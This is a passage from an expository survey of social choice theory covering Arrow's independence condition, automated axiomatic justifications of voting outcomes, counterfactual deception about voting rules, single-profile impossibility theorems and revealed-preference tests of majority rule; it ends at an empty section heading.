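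He then considers an observer who receives only these hints. Before hearing anyone's ranking, she lists the possible states of the world, each specifying what every alternative would be like for every person. She considers every profile possible, and many states may fit the same profile. When the rankings arrive, she discards the states that do not fit them and ranks the alternatives by adding up how good she judges each one to be across the remaining states. If everyone prefers x to y, she prefers x in every remaining state, so she satisfies the Pareto condition. People are numbered at random, so she treats them alike and none of them is a dictator. Since she has a ranking for every profile, Arrow's theorem applies, and she must violate independence.

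Pearce concludes that a rational and sympathetic observer needs the information that independence requires her to ignore. He reads the theorem as showing only that discarding useful information has bad consequences. To resist this conclusion, a defender of independence would have to say that the observer should be less consistent, sometimes override unanimous preferences, or favour someone, and none of these options is attractive.

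At P, persons 4 and 5 rank c between b and a, which could be a sign that they like b a lot more than a. At Q they rank c last, which removes that sign. Sen had warned that such signs can mislead, since many alternatives may fit into a small gap in a person's preferences while a large gap contains none. Pearce's argument doesn't require the sign to be reliable, as long as the observer would sometimes want to take account of it. But the argument proves only that she must violate independence somewhere in the table, not that she should switch between P and Q, as the Borda count does. Pearce also assumes, as Arrow did, that people report their rankings honestly, so a group whose members might lie could still have practical reasons to ignore c.

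Pearce's argument depends on unobserved profiles as much as Arrow's did. The observer will hear only one set of rankings, and any decision she makes will be compatible with independence alone. Pearce can show a violation only because the observer also has a plan for the rankings she might have heard.

### Preferences that could not have been different

Arrow and Kolm both give reasons to consider preferences that people might have had, but some preferences could hardly have been different. When Samuelson finally rejected independence in 1987, he used an example in which two people divide apples. Fleurbaey and Mongin point out that if each person cares only about getting more apples, only one profile is possible. No rule could therefore violate independence in Samuelson's example.

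Nguyen (2019), in *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference*, studies a less extreme case, in which one person's ranking is fixed and the others can vary freely. That person might have religious convictions so central to her that she would not be the same person without them. She might also be a planner designing a rule for a group that includes herself. She knows her own preferences but may not know the others', so Arrow's appeal to ignorance gives her no reason to consider profiles in which her own are different.

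The same problem arises in the philosophy of science. In 2011 Samir Okasha suggested treating the choice between scientific theories as a social choice problem, with criteria such as accuracy, simplicity and scope in place of voters. If Arrow's conditions apply there, no acceptable method can combine the criteria into an overall ranking. Michael Morreau replied in 2015 that the full domain is too large. Different data could have made another theory the most accurate, but if one theory is simpler than another, it is necessarily simpler. Okasha was inclined to agree about simplicity, but added that without a proof nobody could say whether fixing the ranking on one criterion is enough to escape Arrow's theorem.

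Fixing one criterion's ranking is enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result, as follows from a result Sakai and Shimoji published in 2006. Suppose simplicity always ranks theory a over b over c, while accuracy and scope can each rank them in any of the six possible orders without ties. There are then 36 possible profiles instead of 216. Consider a rule that always puts a first and then ranks b and c as accuracy does. It always produces a ranking. It satisfies the Pareto condition, because the criteria can never all rank b or c above a, and if they all rank b and c the same way, so does the rule. It satisfies independence, because the order of b and c depends only on how accuracy ranks those two, and a is always first. Simplicity is not a dictator, since c can come above b, and neither is accuracy, since a stays first even if accuracy ranks it last.

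Nguyen considers a rule that satisfies the Pareto condition and independence when one criterion has a fixed ranking without ties and the others can have any rankings without ties. A criterion decides a pair of alternatives if the overall ranking of the two always agrees with that criterion. Nguyen shows that for any three alternatives, either the fixed criterion decides at least one pair of them, or some other single criterion decides all three pairs. If the rule has no dictator, the fixed criterion must therefore decide at least one pair.

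In the example, simplicity decides a against b and a against c. Theory a therefore comes first even if accuracy and scope both put it last, and scope has no influence at all. A rule can spread influence more widely when there are more theories to rank. With five, it could put the simplest one first, let accuracy order the next two, and let scope order the last two. Simplicity would still determine the overall structure, with accuracy and scope each ordering only one pair.

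Nguyen thinks this could be reasonable for scientific theories. A very complicated theory may fit the data well only because it also fits the noise. A rule of this kind can use simplicity to move such theories down the ranking and then let accuracy order the rest. But he sees no obvious reason to give a person extra influence because her preferences are fixed, as they are for the planner who knows her own ranking. If she wants a rule without a dictator that satisfies the Pareto condition and independence, she has to accept one under which the group's ranking must follow hers on at least one pair of alternatives, even if everyone else disagrees with her.

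## Justifying a single outcome by proof from axioms

If the group chooses b at P, the three people who prefer a will want a reason. The group could cite the Borda count, but then it would have to defend that rule at every other profile too. *Arguing about Voting Rules* (Cailloux and Endriss, 2016) proposes defending only the outcome at hand, with a step-by-step proof that anyone who accepts certain axioms must also accept that outcome.

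They imagined a program that asks a person to agree to a few simple cases. In their example, two people rank a over b over c and a third ranks c over b over a. The program asks whether a should win if the first person voted alone. It then asks whether all three alternatives should tie if only the other two voted, since their rankings are exact opposites. Finally, it asks whether the first person's vote should break this tie when all three vote. Anyone who says yes to all three questions has agreed that a should win.

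### What counts as a justification

Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, turned this idea into a general definition. An *instance* of an axiom is what it requires in one particular case. For example, one instance of the Pareto condition is that c must not win at P, because everyone prefers b to c. A justification consists of a set of axioms, called the *normative basis*, and a finite set of their instances, called the *explanation*. It has to meet four conditions:

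- Every rule that obeys the instances picks the outcome in question, and this stops being true if any instance is left out.
- Every instance belongs to an axiom in the normative basis.
- The axioms come from a list that the audience can be expected to accept.
- At least one rule satisfies all the axioms in the basis.

Without the last condition, a contradictory set of axioms could justify any outcome. Boixel and Endriss prove that when the condition holds, the same basis cannot justify two different outcomes at the same profile.

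### A derivation of b at P

The axioms in this derivation cover groups of different sizes, so a rule's table needs extra rows for smaller and larger groups. Rules may also declare ties. Three of the axioms are new. *Faithfulness* requires that if only one person votes, her first choice wins. *Cancellation* requires a tie among all alternatives if every pairwise vote is tied. *Reinforcement* requires that if some alternatives win in both of two separate groups of voters, exactly those shared alternatives must win when the groups vote together.

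The derivation adds six invented voters to the five real ones. Two rank a over c over b, two rank c over b over a, and two rank b over a over c. These rankings appear in the table as acb, cba and bac.

| Step | Voters | Winners | Reason | Does the group hold this profile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | acb, cba, bac | a, b, c | anonymity and neutrality | no |
| 2 | all six invented voters | a, b, c | reinforcement, from two copies of step 1 | no |
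| 3 | two each of abc, cba, bca, acb | a, b, c | cancellation | no |
| 4 | abc, bac | a, b | Pareto excludes c; anonymity and neutrality treat a and b alike | no |
| 5 | bac | b | faithfulness | no |
| 6 | all eleven voters, from steps 3 to 5 | b | reinforcement | no |
| 7 | the five real voters | b | reinforcement, from steps 2 and 6 | yes |

Step 7 works because all three alternatives tie among the invented voters. By reinforcement, any alternative that wins at P must still win when these voters join. Only b wins among the eleven voters, so only b can win at P. Cailloux and Endriss give an algorithm that uses steps of this kind to derive the Borda winner at any profile.

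The derivation gives an outsider another joint test of the six axioms it uses. If she sees the group choose a at P, she can conclude that its rule violates at least one of them. But six of the seven steps concern profiles the group does not hold.

A much shorter justification for a uses Condorcet consistency, which requires a to win at P in one step, without using any other profile. Cailloux and Endriss use this same profile to show how someone might attack the Borda count, and they concede that a proof from Borda's axioms is unlikely to be a convincing defence. They suggest attacking Condorcet consistency instead, with an example, based on an argument of Fishburn's, that has 101 voters and nine alternatives. One alternative, w, beats each of the others in pairwise votes, but nobody ranks it first and 19 voters rank it last. Fifty voters rank another alternative first, and nobody ranks it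 below fifth.

Nobody can consistently accept all the axioms behind both proofs. Among the eleven voters, b beats a by six votes to five and beats c by seven to four, so Condorcet consistency requires b to win. At P, it requires a to win. But because the invented voters are tied, reinforcement requires the same winner in both cases. Someone who likes both axioms, as well as anonymity and neutrality, has to give up one of the four before she can rely on either proof.

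### Proofs without invented voters

Boixel and Endriss let a proof refer to part of the real electorate but not to additional people, a restriction they consider reasonable when explaining a result to human users. This rules out the derivation above, which adds six voters. Arrow's appeal to ignorance does little to justify adding them, since a committee usually knows how many members it has.

Boixel and Endriss examined how much they could still prove at each of the 216 profiles of three people and three alternatives. Their axioms were the six from the derivation plus Condorcet consistency. At the 12 profiles with a majority cycle, they could justify only a three-way tie. The other 204 have a Condorcet winner, which Condorcet consistency justifies immediately. Without that axiom, they could still justify the Condorcet winner at 168 of the 204.

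The 36 failures include 18 profiles like the one in which two people rank a over b over c and the third ranks b over c over a. In this profile, a is the Condorcet winner, but the Borda count gives a tie between a and b. The Borda count satisfies the other six axioms, so they cannot imply that a wins alone. They do not imply the tie either, unless the proof may use profiles with more than three voters. With at most three voters, Black's rule, which uses the Borda count only if there is no Condorcet winner, satisfies all seven axioms and chooses a.

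### How long the proofs are and how to find them

A proof that takes a thousand steps will persuade few people. Peters, Procaccia and colleagues (2020) showed in *Explainable Voting* that the number of steps needed to prove a Borda outcome grows at most in proportion to m², where m is the number of alternatives, and that this bound does not depend on the number of voters. In one of their examples, with eight voters and four alternatives, the proof takes three short paragraphs, although it copies each voter 16 times to make an electorate of 128.

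They also proved that, with these axioms, almost no profile has a much shorter proof. The Borda outcome depends only on the margins in the m(m − 1)/2 pairwise votes. Each starting point of a proof, such as a tie at a symmetric profile, settles the outcome for only one pattern of margins and its multiples. If a proof has fewer starting points than there are pairs, then at almost every profile with many voters, some other rule agrees with everything in the proof but chooses a different outcome. The proof fails because it must exclude every such rule.

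For plurality rule and approval voting, in which people mark every alternative they find acceptable, the necessary proof length grows only in proportion to m. The difference hardly matters for a choice among four restaurants, which form six pairs, but it matters a lot for a pilot system that uses the Borda count to allocate food donations among hundreds of organisations, since 300 organisations form 44,850 pairs. Peters and colleagues consider a proof of that length useless in practice, though they leave open whether different axioms might allow a shorter one.

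To find a proof, a computer can assume that the desired outcome does not win and search for a smallest set of axiom instances that contradicts this assumption. Boixel and Endriss's program needed 5 to 30 minutes for three voters and three alternatives, mostly because it began by listing every instance of every axiom. The program in *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions* (Nardi, Boixel and Endriss, 2022) starts with the instances that mention only the actual profile. If these are not enough for a proof, it adds instances that link this profile to others, then instances that link those to further profiles, and so on.

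With three alternatives and up to 12 voters, the new program took at most 26 seconds and found a justification for all but two of the profiles tested, counting profiles that differ only in names as one. With four alternatives and up to eight voters, it took at most about nine minutes and found a justification for 74% of profiles. Every outcome it justified was necessarily the Borda outcome, because the Borda count satisfies all the axioms used and a justification must hold for every rule that satisfies them.

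The program had no access to invented voters, and sometimes it failed where the result looks obvious. At one profile, three people rank c over a over b and the fourth ranks a over b over c. The Borda count chooses c, which three of the four rank first, but the axioms used do not imply this without a larger electorate. (Condorcet consistency, which was not among them, would have settled it at once.)

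### Do people accept the explanations?

In *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*, Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022) tested simpler explanations on 465 people. Each participant played one of 29 voters choosing among three brands of cereal. The experimenters assigned her a ranking of the brands and paid her a bonus that depended on how high the winner was in that ranking. She saw everyone's rankings and the winner, but not the rule used to choose it. The winner was never her first choice. She then rated her satisfaction with the result and her acceptance of it from 1 to 5, and could name another brand she thought should have won.

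Some participants saw no explanation, and some saw reasons other people had written and voted for. Others saw reasons a program had picked from six measures on which the winner came out best, such as first places, Borda points or fewest last places. Explanations raised satisfaction and acceptance when the winner was the participant's last choice. The program's reasons did about as well as the human ones on both ratings and did better at reducing the share of participants who thought another brand should have won.

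These results are encouraging, but they concern facts about the actual ballots. Participants did not have to accept a step about an imaginary election, so the study is only weak evidence that people would accept a derivation like the one for b. Nardi and colleagues wrote in the same year that designers still needed a user study to learn which justifications people understand and accept. In *Automated justification of collective decisions*, Endriss (2022) announced an online version of their program that lets users rate its justifications.

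The experiment also used each of two sets of ballots twice, with a different winner each time. In one version the winner led only in first places, and in the other it led on the remaining five measures. The program could therefore give true reasons for either winner.

### Explaining an outcome by a rule that nobody used

A correct proof can also make a false account of the procedure more convincing. In the earlier example, an official tells a Borda supporter that the group used the Borda count when it used Black's rule. If person 3 ranks c over a over b and the others vote as they do at P, the majorities form a cycle, and the Borda count gives b 6 points, a 5 and c 4, so b wins under both rules. The official can then support the false claim with a correct proof from Borda's axioms that b should win.

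Everything the member can check is true, but the official has given her a false belief about what the group would have chosen at other profiles (such as P). Abramowitz and Mattei call this *counterfactual deception*.

Whether this matters depends on what condition the member wanted the decision to meet. Abramowitz and Mattei call a deception *material* to someone if the actual decision meets her condition and the one described to her doesn't, or vice versa. A lie about the rule is immaterial if her condition concerns only the ballots, the outcome or both. It can be material if her condition refers to the rule, alone or together with the ballots or the outcome, as most axioms in social choice theory do.

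Publishing the ballots does not expose the deception. According to *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022), the methods it surveyed for justifying voting results already reveal every ballot. Besides an audit of the rule, Abramowitz and Mattei mention two things that could expose the deception: a comparison of the explanations different members received, and a series of decisions whose explanations have to be consistent. If the group later holds P and chooses a, the Borda supporter will know something is wrong, provided she can assume the rule has not changed.

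A group can also mislead itself when it justifies outcomes this way. Boixel and Endriss suggest that people who cannot agree on a rule might rank sets of axioms and always choose the outcome justified by the highest-ranked set that applies. If they rank Condorcet consistency first and Borda's axioms second, they are using Black's rule, perhaps without knowing it. When there is no Condorcet winner, they will cite reinforcement, which their procedure violates. It chooses a at P and declares a tie for the six invented voters, but it chooses b when all eleven vote together. Abramowitz and Mattei prove that a procedure of this kind can violate every axiom on its list, even if all of them are intraprofile.

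### What a defender can reply

One reply is that the proof concerns what the group should choose, not how it chose. Boixel and Endriss imagine a society whose statutes prescribe a rule that many members don't understand. Its election committee publishes the ballots so that anyone can check the count, and adds a justification based on whatever axioms members are likely to find convincing, even if those axioms don't characterise the rule. These axioms require b whichever rule produced it, so saying so is misleading only if someone also says or implies that the group's rule satisfies these axioms.

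This is a good answer for people who care only about the outcome. But if a won at P because person 1 always gets her way, it does not help persons 4 and 5, since Condorcet consistency would still justify a.

The defender has a stronger case if the group announces its rule and cites only axioms that the rule satisfies. Peters and colleagues have this in mind for the Borda count. A group can promise in advance that its decisions will have certain properties, then use the proof to show that it has kept the promise in this case, which a table of Borda points would not show. In their summary for NeurIPS (2020), the reviewers of *Explainable Voting* observe that someone who wants a choice to follow from fixed axioms would naturally prefer an explanation in terms of those axioms.

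Once the rule is public, people who do not care about axioms can have a simpler explanation. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025) takes the rule as given and looks for a smallest set of pairwise results that guarantees the winner, whatever the other results. If the group at P chooses the alternative that wins the most pairwise contests, the explanation for a is that it beat b and c, which makes it the winner whatever the result between b and c.

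## Impossibility theorems that use one fixed profile

Samuelson insisted that welfare economics needs only the preferences people actually have. In the 1970s several theorists set out to show that he could not escape Arrow's conclusion that way, and that anyone who ranks social states from people's rankings alone, without comparing how well off different people are, ends up letting one person dictate. Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng published an impossibility theorem for one fixed profile in 1976, and Parks (1976) independently reached a similar result in *An Impossibility Theorem for Fixed Preferences*. The neatest version is in Pollak (1979), *Bergson-Samuelson Social Welfare Functions and the Theory of Social Choice*.

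### Using more alternatives instead of more profiles

Independence restricts how the group ranks one pair of alternatives across two profiles, so it has no effect when there is only one profile, and these theorems need a substitute. Feldman and Serrano (2008), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, call *single-profile neutrality* the natural replacement. It requires the group to treat two pairs of alternatives alike if both pairs divide people in the same way at the fixed profile.

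This can replace a counterfactual profile. Suppose the five people who hold P also rank three more alternatives, d, e and f. Persons 1 to 3 rank all six in alphabetical order, and persons 4 and 5 rank them b, c, a, e, d, f. Their rankings of a, b and c are the ones in P, while their rankings of d, e and f have the same form as Q. The Borda count gives b 22 points, a 21, d 8 and e 7, so it ranks b over a but d over e. Yet the same three people prefer a to b and d to e, and the other two have the opposite preference in both cases. The Borda count's switch between P and Q, which nobody could observe while the group held only P, is now visible within a single profile.

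An impossibility theorem can use one fixed profile instead of many if people's preferences over the alternatives in that profile are varied enough. In *The Single Profile Analogues to Multi-Profile Theorems* (1980; journal publication 1984), Rubinstein used mathematical logic to study the correspondence between single-profile and multi-profile theorems.

### The theorem

The theorem concerns a fixed profile and a group ranking that may contain ties but no cycles. Fleurbaey and Mongin give a version, essentially Pollak's, that also covers the results of Kemp and Ng and of Parks. Besides the Pareto condition, it has two conditions:

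- *Richness*: for every logically possible profile of rankings of three labels a, b and c, there are three distinct alternatives x, y and z that the actual people rank just as that profile ranks a, b and c.
- *Single-profile neutrality*: for all alternatives x, y, z and w, if each person prefers x to y exactly when she prefers z to w, and y to x exactly when she prefers w to z, then the group ranks x at least as high as y exactly when it ranks z at least as high as w.

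If all three hold, there is one person such that the group ranks x above y whenever she strictly prefers x to y.

### A proof for two people

Feldman and Serrano prove a version for two people that needs far less variety. They assume only that there are three alternatives x, y and z such that both people prefer x to y but disagree about how each compares with z. They also strengthen the Pareto condition slightly, so that the group must rank one alternative above another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

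The proof begins by showing that if the group sides with one of the two people, Ruth or Tom, in one disagreement, it always sides with that person. Suppose Ruth prefers v to w, Tom prefers w to v, and the group ranks v above w. Now take any other pair, s and t, where Ruth prefers s to t. If Tom does not prefer t, the group ranks s above t by the Pareto condition. If he does prefer t, the two disagree about s and t exactly as they did about v and w, so the group ranks s above t by neutrality. The group follows Ruth in both cases, so she is a dictator.

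It remains to show that somebody prevails once. Both people prefer x to y, and they disagree about z, so one of them, say Ruth, ranks z over x over y, and the other, Tom, ranks x over y over z. The group ranks x above y by the Pareto condition. If it ranks x above z, Tom has prevailed, and if it ranks z above x, Ruth has. If it ties x and z, then z must rank above y because x does, so Ruth has prevailed on z against y. One of them is therefore a dictator however the group ranks x and z.

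The smallest example has three alternatives. Person 1 ranks a over b over c, and person 2 ranks c over a over b. Because both rank a over b, the Pareto condition requires the group to do the same, and only five of the 13 possible group rankings do.

| Group ranking | What happens |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | person 1 is a dictator |
| c, a, b | person 2 is a dictator |
| a, c, b | not neutral: person 1 prevails on a against c, person 2 on b against c |
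| a and c tied, then b | not neutral: the same disagreement gives a tie for a and c but not for b and c |
| a, then b and c tied | not neutral: the same disagreement gives a tie for b and c but not for a and c |

Majority voting produces none of these. It puts a above b and ties c with both of them, which is not a consistent ranking.

### Three people

This proof does not extend to larger groups. Feldman and Serrano give an example with three people and four alternatives in which majority rule works perfectly well:

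| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | c | a | a |
| Second | b | a | c | c |
| Third | c | b | d | b |
| Fourth | d | d | b | d |

Everyone prefers a to b, and people disagree about how c compares with a and with b, so their preferences are varied enough for the two-person theorem. But the majority ranking is consistent and neutral, and it satisfies the Pareto condition. It also makes nobody a dictator, because it contradicts each person's preference on some pair of options.

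Feldman and Serrano restore the impossibility by strengthening two assumptions. They add monotonicity to neutrality. If the group ranks x above y, it must also rank w above z whenever everyone who prefers x to y also prefers w to z, and everyone who prefers z to w also prefers y to x. They also require more disagreement. Call a set of people *decisive* if the group ranking follows them on every pair they all rank the same way. For every decisive set of two or more people, there must be three alternatives x, y and z such that some members rank x over y over z, the rest rank z over x over y, and everyone outside the set ranks y over z over x.

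The example fails this requirement. Under majority rule, persons 2 and 3 together are decisive, and the only pair on which both oppose person 1 is c against b. To meet the requirement, person 1 would have to place a third alternative between b and c, but she ranks them next to each other.

Now exchange a and b in person 3's ranking, so that it becomes b, c, d, a. Majority rule puts a above b, b above c and c above a, which is a cycle. One can also check directly that no other ranking would do:

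1. Everyone prefers b to d, so the group must too. Persons 1 and 2 rank a above both, while person 3 ranks it below both.
2. If the group ranks b above a, person 3 has prevailed against the other two. Neutrality with monotonicity then makes her a dictator.
3. Otherwise a is at least level with b and therefore above d. Persons 1 and 2 have prevailed against person 3, so they are decisive, and the group must rank a above b.
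4. If the group ranks a above c, person 1 has prevailed alone, because the others prefer c. She is a dictator.
5. Otherwise c is at least level with a and therefore above b. Person 2 has prevailed alone, because the others prefer b to c, and he is a dictator.

Feldman and Serrano's general proof works the same way. The Pareto condition makes the whole group decisive. Disagreement inside any decisive set of two or more people makes some smaller set decisive, and this step repeats until one person is left.

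They remark that dropping d from this example would leave Condorcet's cycle. Majority rule would still fail, but the impossibility would disappear. Without d there is no pair on which everyone agrees, so the group could declare a, b and c all tied without violating any of the conditions.

### How much variety Pollak's condition requires

Pollak's richness condition requires much more than this. Feldman and Serrano count the preference patterns it requires over three alternatives when nobody is indifferent, treating patterns as the same if they differ only in the names of the alternatives. There are six for two people, 36 for three and 6ⁿ⁻¹ for n. Feldman and Serrano do not calculate how many alternatives are needed to produce all these patterns, but a minimum is easy to derive. If the names matter, n people can rank three alternatives in 6ⁿ ways. Each ordered choice of three actual alternatives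 supplies one of these patterns, and m alternatives allow m(m − 1)(m − 2) such choices, so m(m − 1)(m − 2) must be at least 6ⁿ.

| People | Patterns required | Minimum number of alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 5 |
| 3 | 216 | 8 |
| 5 | 7,776 | 21 |
| 10 | 60,466,176 | 394 |

Richness requires at least this many alternatives, but having them does not guarantee it, since many triples may repeat the same pattern. If indifference is allowed, there are 13 ways to rank three alternatives instead of six, and the minimum for five people rises from 21 to 73. Parks used a similar condition that he says requires at least 3ⁿ alternatives, or 243 for five people. Profile P has three alternatives and contains six of the 7,776 patterns.

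A committee considering a handful of proposals will therefore never satisfy Pollak's condition. Welfare economists, however, may be comparing infinitely many distributions of goods. Their usual assumptions about tastes exclude some patterns of opinion, but Fleurbaey and Mongin report that versions of the theorem hold under those assumptions too. Feldman and Serrano's own condition, which the last example meets with four alternatives, shows that most of the variety Pollak required is unnecessary.

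### Samuelson's chocolates

In his 1977 reply to Kemp and Ng, Samuelson accepted the mathematics but attacked neutrality, calling it "gratuitous" and, in another passage that Feldman and Serrano quote, "monstrously 'unreasonable'". In his example, 100 chocolates are to be divided between two people, each hungry enough to eat them all. If the first person has all 100, many people would think it an improvement to give one of them to the second. The first person prefers the original division and the second prefers the new one, and they disagree in the same way about every other transfer from her to him. So if the group approves of the first transfer, neutrality requires it to approve of all the others and to rank giving the second person everything as best.

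Feldman and Serrano think the example is vivid but does not give a compelling reason to drop neutrality. They suggest that society could refuse to call the first transfer an improvement. If it considers the two divisions equally good, neutrality implies only that all 101 divisions are equally good, which is at least consistent.

This reply works only because every chocolate always goes to someone. Suppose some can be thrown away, and consider three divisions: 50 each, 49 each, and 60 for the first person with 40 for the second. Both people prefer 50 each to 49 each, and they disagree about the third division against either of the others. The two-person theorem needs no more variety in preferences than this. Ranking all divisions as tied would now violate the Pareto condition, and neutrality would require the group to rank divisions by how many chocolates one particular person gets. So Samuelson's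 absurd conclusion returns once waste is possible, even though this possibility should make no difference to how fairly people divide what they keep.

Their other reply is that neutrality holds for majority voting, and for any procedure that counts only who prefers what and ignores how strongly. This is a good reason to take the condition seriously in an election, where most people do not want officials to decide which candidates deserve extra help. But if three people divided chocolates by majority vote, any two could take everything from the third, so the reply is a poor reason to impose neutrality on that kind of division.

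The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Arrow's theorem agrees with Samuelson. Neutrality excludes information that the entry considers ethically relevant, such as who is rich and who is poor, because it lets a rule use only people's preferences over the alternatives. Independence alone does not exclude this information. An observer can approve of taking a chocolate from someone who has 100 and disapprove of taking someone's only chocolate, because these are different pairs of alternatives and independence does not require different pairs to be treated alike.

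Sen nevertheless saw little difference between the two kinds of theorem in this respect. Arrow did not assume neutrality, but the usual proof of his theorem derives a form of it from his conditions, so anyone who objects to neutrality must also object to at least one of Arrow's conditions. Fleurbaey and Mongin agree, and they criticise Samuelson for ridiculing neutrality while continuing to praise independence. But this makes the chocolates example an argument against Arrow's conditions as well, without making neutrality more attractive.

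### Testing the condition on profile P

An outsider who sees only P can check single-profile neutrality but not independence. At P, people divide over a against b just as they do over a against c, so single-profile neutrality requires the group to rank a above both b and c, below both, or level with both. Six of the 13 possible group rankings violate this requirement, including the Borda ranking of b over a over c. If the outsider sees that ranking, she has shown that the rule violates single-profile neutrality without assuming anything about what the group would have done at other profiles.

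The Pareto condition also requires the group to rank b above c. That leaves only two possible rankings, a over b over c and b over c over a. The result is a small impossibility theorem for P alone, because the group's ranking must match either that of persons 1 to 3 or that of persons 4 and 5, and everyone whose ranking it matches counts as a dictator.

This isn't necessarily a problem, as Hylland observed, and Feldman and Serrano call such dictators innocuous. They say dictatorship should still worry us because other societies, with other fixed profiles, may have dictators who are not innocuous. But this argument relies on the counterfactual profiles that the theorem was meant to avoid.

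Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, calls a profile *dictatorial* for a rule if the group ranking matches some person's ranking and nobody with a different ranking could change the result by changing her own ranking alone. An observer who sees only one profile can check the first condition but not the second, which depends on profiles that nobody holds. P is dictatorial for pairwise majority even in this stronger sense, because neither person 4 nor person 5 can overturn a result that the other three support. If person 3 instead ranked b over a over c, the majority ranking would match hers, but the profile would not be dictatorial, because person 1 could change the result by moving c above a.

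Bonifacio proves that a rule is a dictatorship exactly when all its profiles are dictatorial, and that independence and the Pareto condition together imply that every profile is dictatorial. His result concerns rules that give a strict ranking at every profile, so applying it to pairwise majority requires adding a way to resolve cycles. With that addition, the profile with person 3's altered ranking is enough to show that majority rule is not a dictatorship. The theorems of the 1970s establish only that someone's preferences match the result.

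### Does failing the test count against a rule?

A rule can fail single-profile neutrality without favouring some alternatives over others, despite the condition's name. The Borda count is neutral in the ordinary sense, but it fails the condition because it counts how far apart people place the alternatives. Persons 4 and 5 rank b two places above a, so their ballots give b four more points than a, and b finishes ahead because the other ballots give a only three more than b. They rank c only one place above a, which gives c two more points than a, and a finishes ahead because the other ballots give it six more than c.

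Anyone who thinks these distances should count, as Pearce's sympathetic observer might, will see nothing wrong with the failure. Someone who distrusts them, perhaps because voters can exaggerate them, has a reason to want the condition. But that reason has to come from outside the profile, because we can tell from the observed ranking only that the group did something other than count who prefers what, not whether that was a mistake.

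Failing the test at P also does not show how the group reached its ranking. A group whose statutes fix the ranking b over a over c would fail in the same way, and so would a group that gave some weight to a fact about b, such as that it helps the poorest member. Of these explanations, only the one in which nobody's preferences matter is plainly objectionable. Passing the test is weak evidence too, because a dictatorship of person 1 passes it at every profile.

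Many real profiles do not allow the test. It requires two pairs of alternatives that divide people in exactly the same way, and P has them because its five members hold only two different rankings. But if there are three candidates and at least one voter holds each of the six possible strict rankings, no two pairs divide the voters alike. For any two different pairs, such as a against b and a against c, some voter prefers the first-named candidate in one and the second-named candidate in the other. No group ranking can then violate single-profile neutrality. In a national election with three candidates, the condition will therefore usually not rule out any group ranking.

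## Records of group choices when preferences are hidden

So far the outsider has known how everyone ranks the alternatives, but often she would not. A court or a central bank committee may announce its decision without saying how its members voted, and a survey of household spending shows what a couple bought but not what each partner wanted.

Suppose the outsider has a record of a group's choices and assumes that nobody's preferences changed while the group made them. The record is *rationalizable* by a given rule if there are preferences the members could have had from which the rule would have produced it. If there are none, she has refuted the rule without finding out what anybody wants. A rule's *empirical content* is the set of possible records it excludes.

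Ray and Zhou (2000), in *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences*, explain why theories of group behaviour are hard to test. When a theory predicts the wrong outcome, either people do not behave as it assumes or the analyst is wrong about their preferences. A correct prediction is just as ambiguous if the preferences are a guess. Experimenters can avoid the problem by treating the preferences as known, but someone who has only a record must judge the theory using whichever preferences make it fit that record best.

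### Majority rule with any number of voters

A person who picks a over b, b over c and c over a cannot be following a ranking, but a group that does the same may be using majority rule, as Condorcet's cycle shows. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that for any pattern of choices between pairs of alternatives, some group of voters with ordinary rankings would produce it under majority rule.

His proof adds two voters for each verdict. To make x beat y, add one voter who ranks x first, y second and the other alternatives below them in some order. Then add another who ranks those other alternatives in the reverse order, followed by x and then y. Both voters prefer x to y, but they disagree about every other pair, so elsewhere their votes cancel out. For a cycle over three alternatives, this gives six voters:

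| Verdict | One added voter | The other added voter |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | a, b, c | c, a, b |
| b over c | b, c, a | a, b, c |
| c over a | c, a, b | b, c, a |

Each verdict wins by four votes to two. Ten alternatives with no ties give 45 verdicts, so the construction needs 90 voters, and each verdict wins by 46 to 44.

Majority rule therefore has no empirical content here if there could be any number of voters. An outsider who knew that the group held P could refute majority rule by seeing the group rank b above a. Without the ballots, she could not refute it even if she saw how the group ranked every pair. Rajat Deb extended McGarvey's result in 1976 to a large class of other voting rules.

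### A known number of voters

McGarvey's construction may need more voters than the group has. With only two voters, x beats y under majority rule only if both prefer x to y. So if a beats b and b beats c in the record, a must also beat c.

Under majority rule, five voters with strict rankings can produce all eight patterns of verdicts on three alternatives, including both cycles, but they cannot produce every pattern on forty-two. Forty-two alternatives form 861 pairs, which allow 2⁸⁶¹ patterns without ties. Five voters can have only about 2⁸⁵⁰ combinations of strict rankings, and each combination produces one pattern, so majority rule among five voters excludes more than 99.9% of the patterns.

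This count shows that refuting records exist, but not how to recognise one. *General revealed preference theory* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2017) studies when such a test is possible, using Karl Popper's distinction between existential and universal claims. One black swan refutes the *universal* claim "all swans are white", but no number of white swans refutes the *existential* claim "there is a black swan".

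A person's choices can refute the claim that some ranking explains them, even though this claim, like the black swan claim, says that something unseen exists. If there are infinitely many possible rankings, nobody can refute it by trying them one at a time. But economists have long known that it is equivalent to a universal claim about choices alone, roughly that they never form a cycle, so one cycle is enough to refute it.

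Chambers and colleagues prove that the same translation works for any theory that would consist of universal claims if its hidden preferences were visible. Neutral and independent rules for a fixed set of people meet this requirement. They assume that each person has a consistent ranking and that the verdict on any pair depends only on which people prefer which alternative, and both assumptions are claims about all alternatives. So some profile explains a record exactly when the record satisfies a certain list of universal conditions that mention only the group's verdicts. A computer program can generate this list. The number of people has to be fixed because each person's ranking is a separate hidden relation in the theory.

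To see why the requirement matters, suppose a theory claims that every man in an infinite population has exactly one female partner and every woman has exactly one male partner, but nobody can see who is matched with whom. The theory is false if the two infinite sets differ in size, but no finite set of observations could show this. Even if the matching were visible, the theory would still make the existential claim that each person has a partner.

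The theorem shows that a list of conditions exists but does not provide the list. Chambers and colleagues describe majority rule as less well understood than unanimity between two people, because most results about it let the number of voters vary. An outsider with a finite record could in principle check every profile, but five people can rank ten alternatives in about 6 × 10³² ways, so she would need a more efficient search. The theorem also does not ensure that her record is long enough to refute anything, and with five voters and three alternatives it is not. The result for voting rules does not cover the Borda count, which violates independence.

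### Committees with overlapping members

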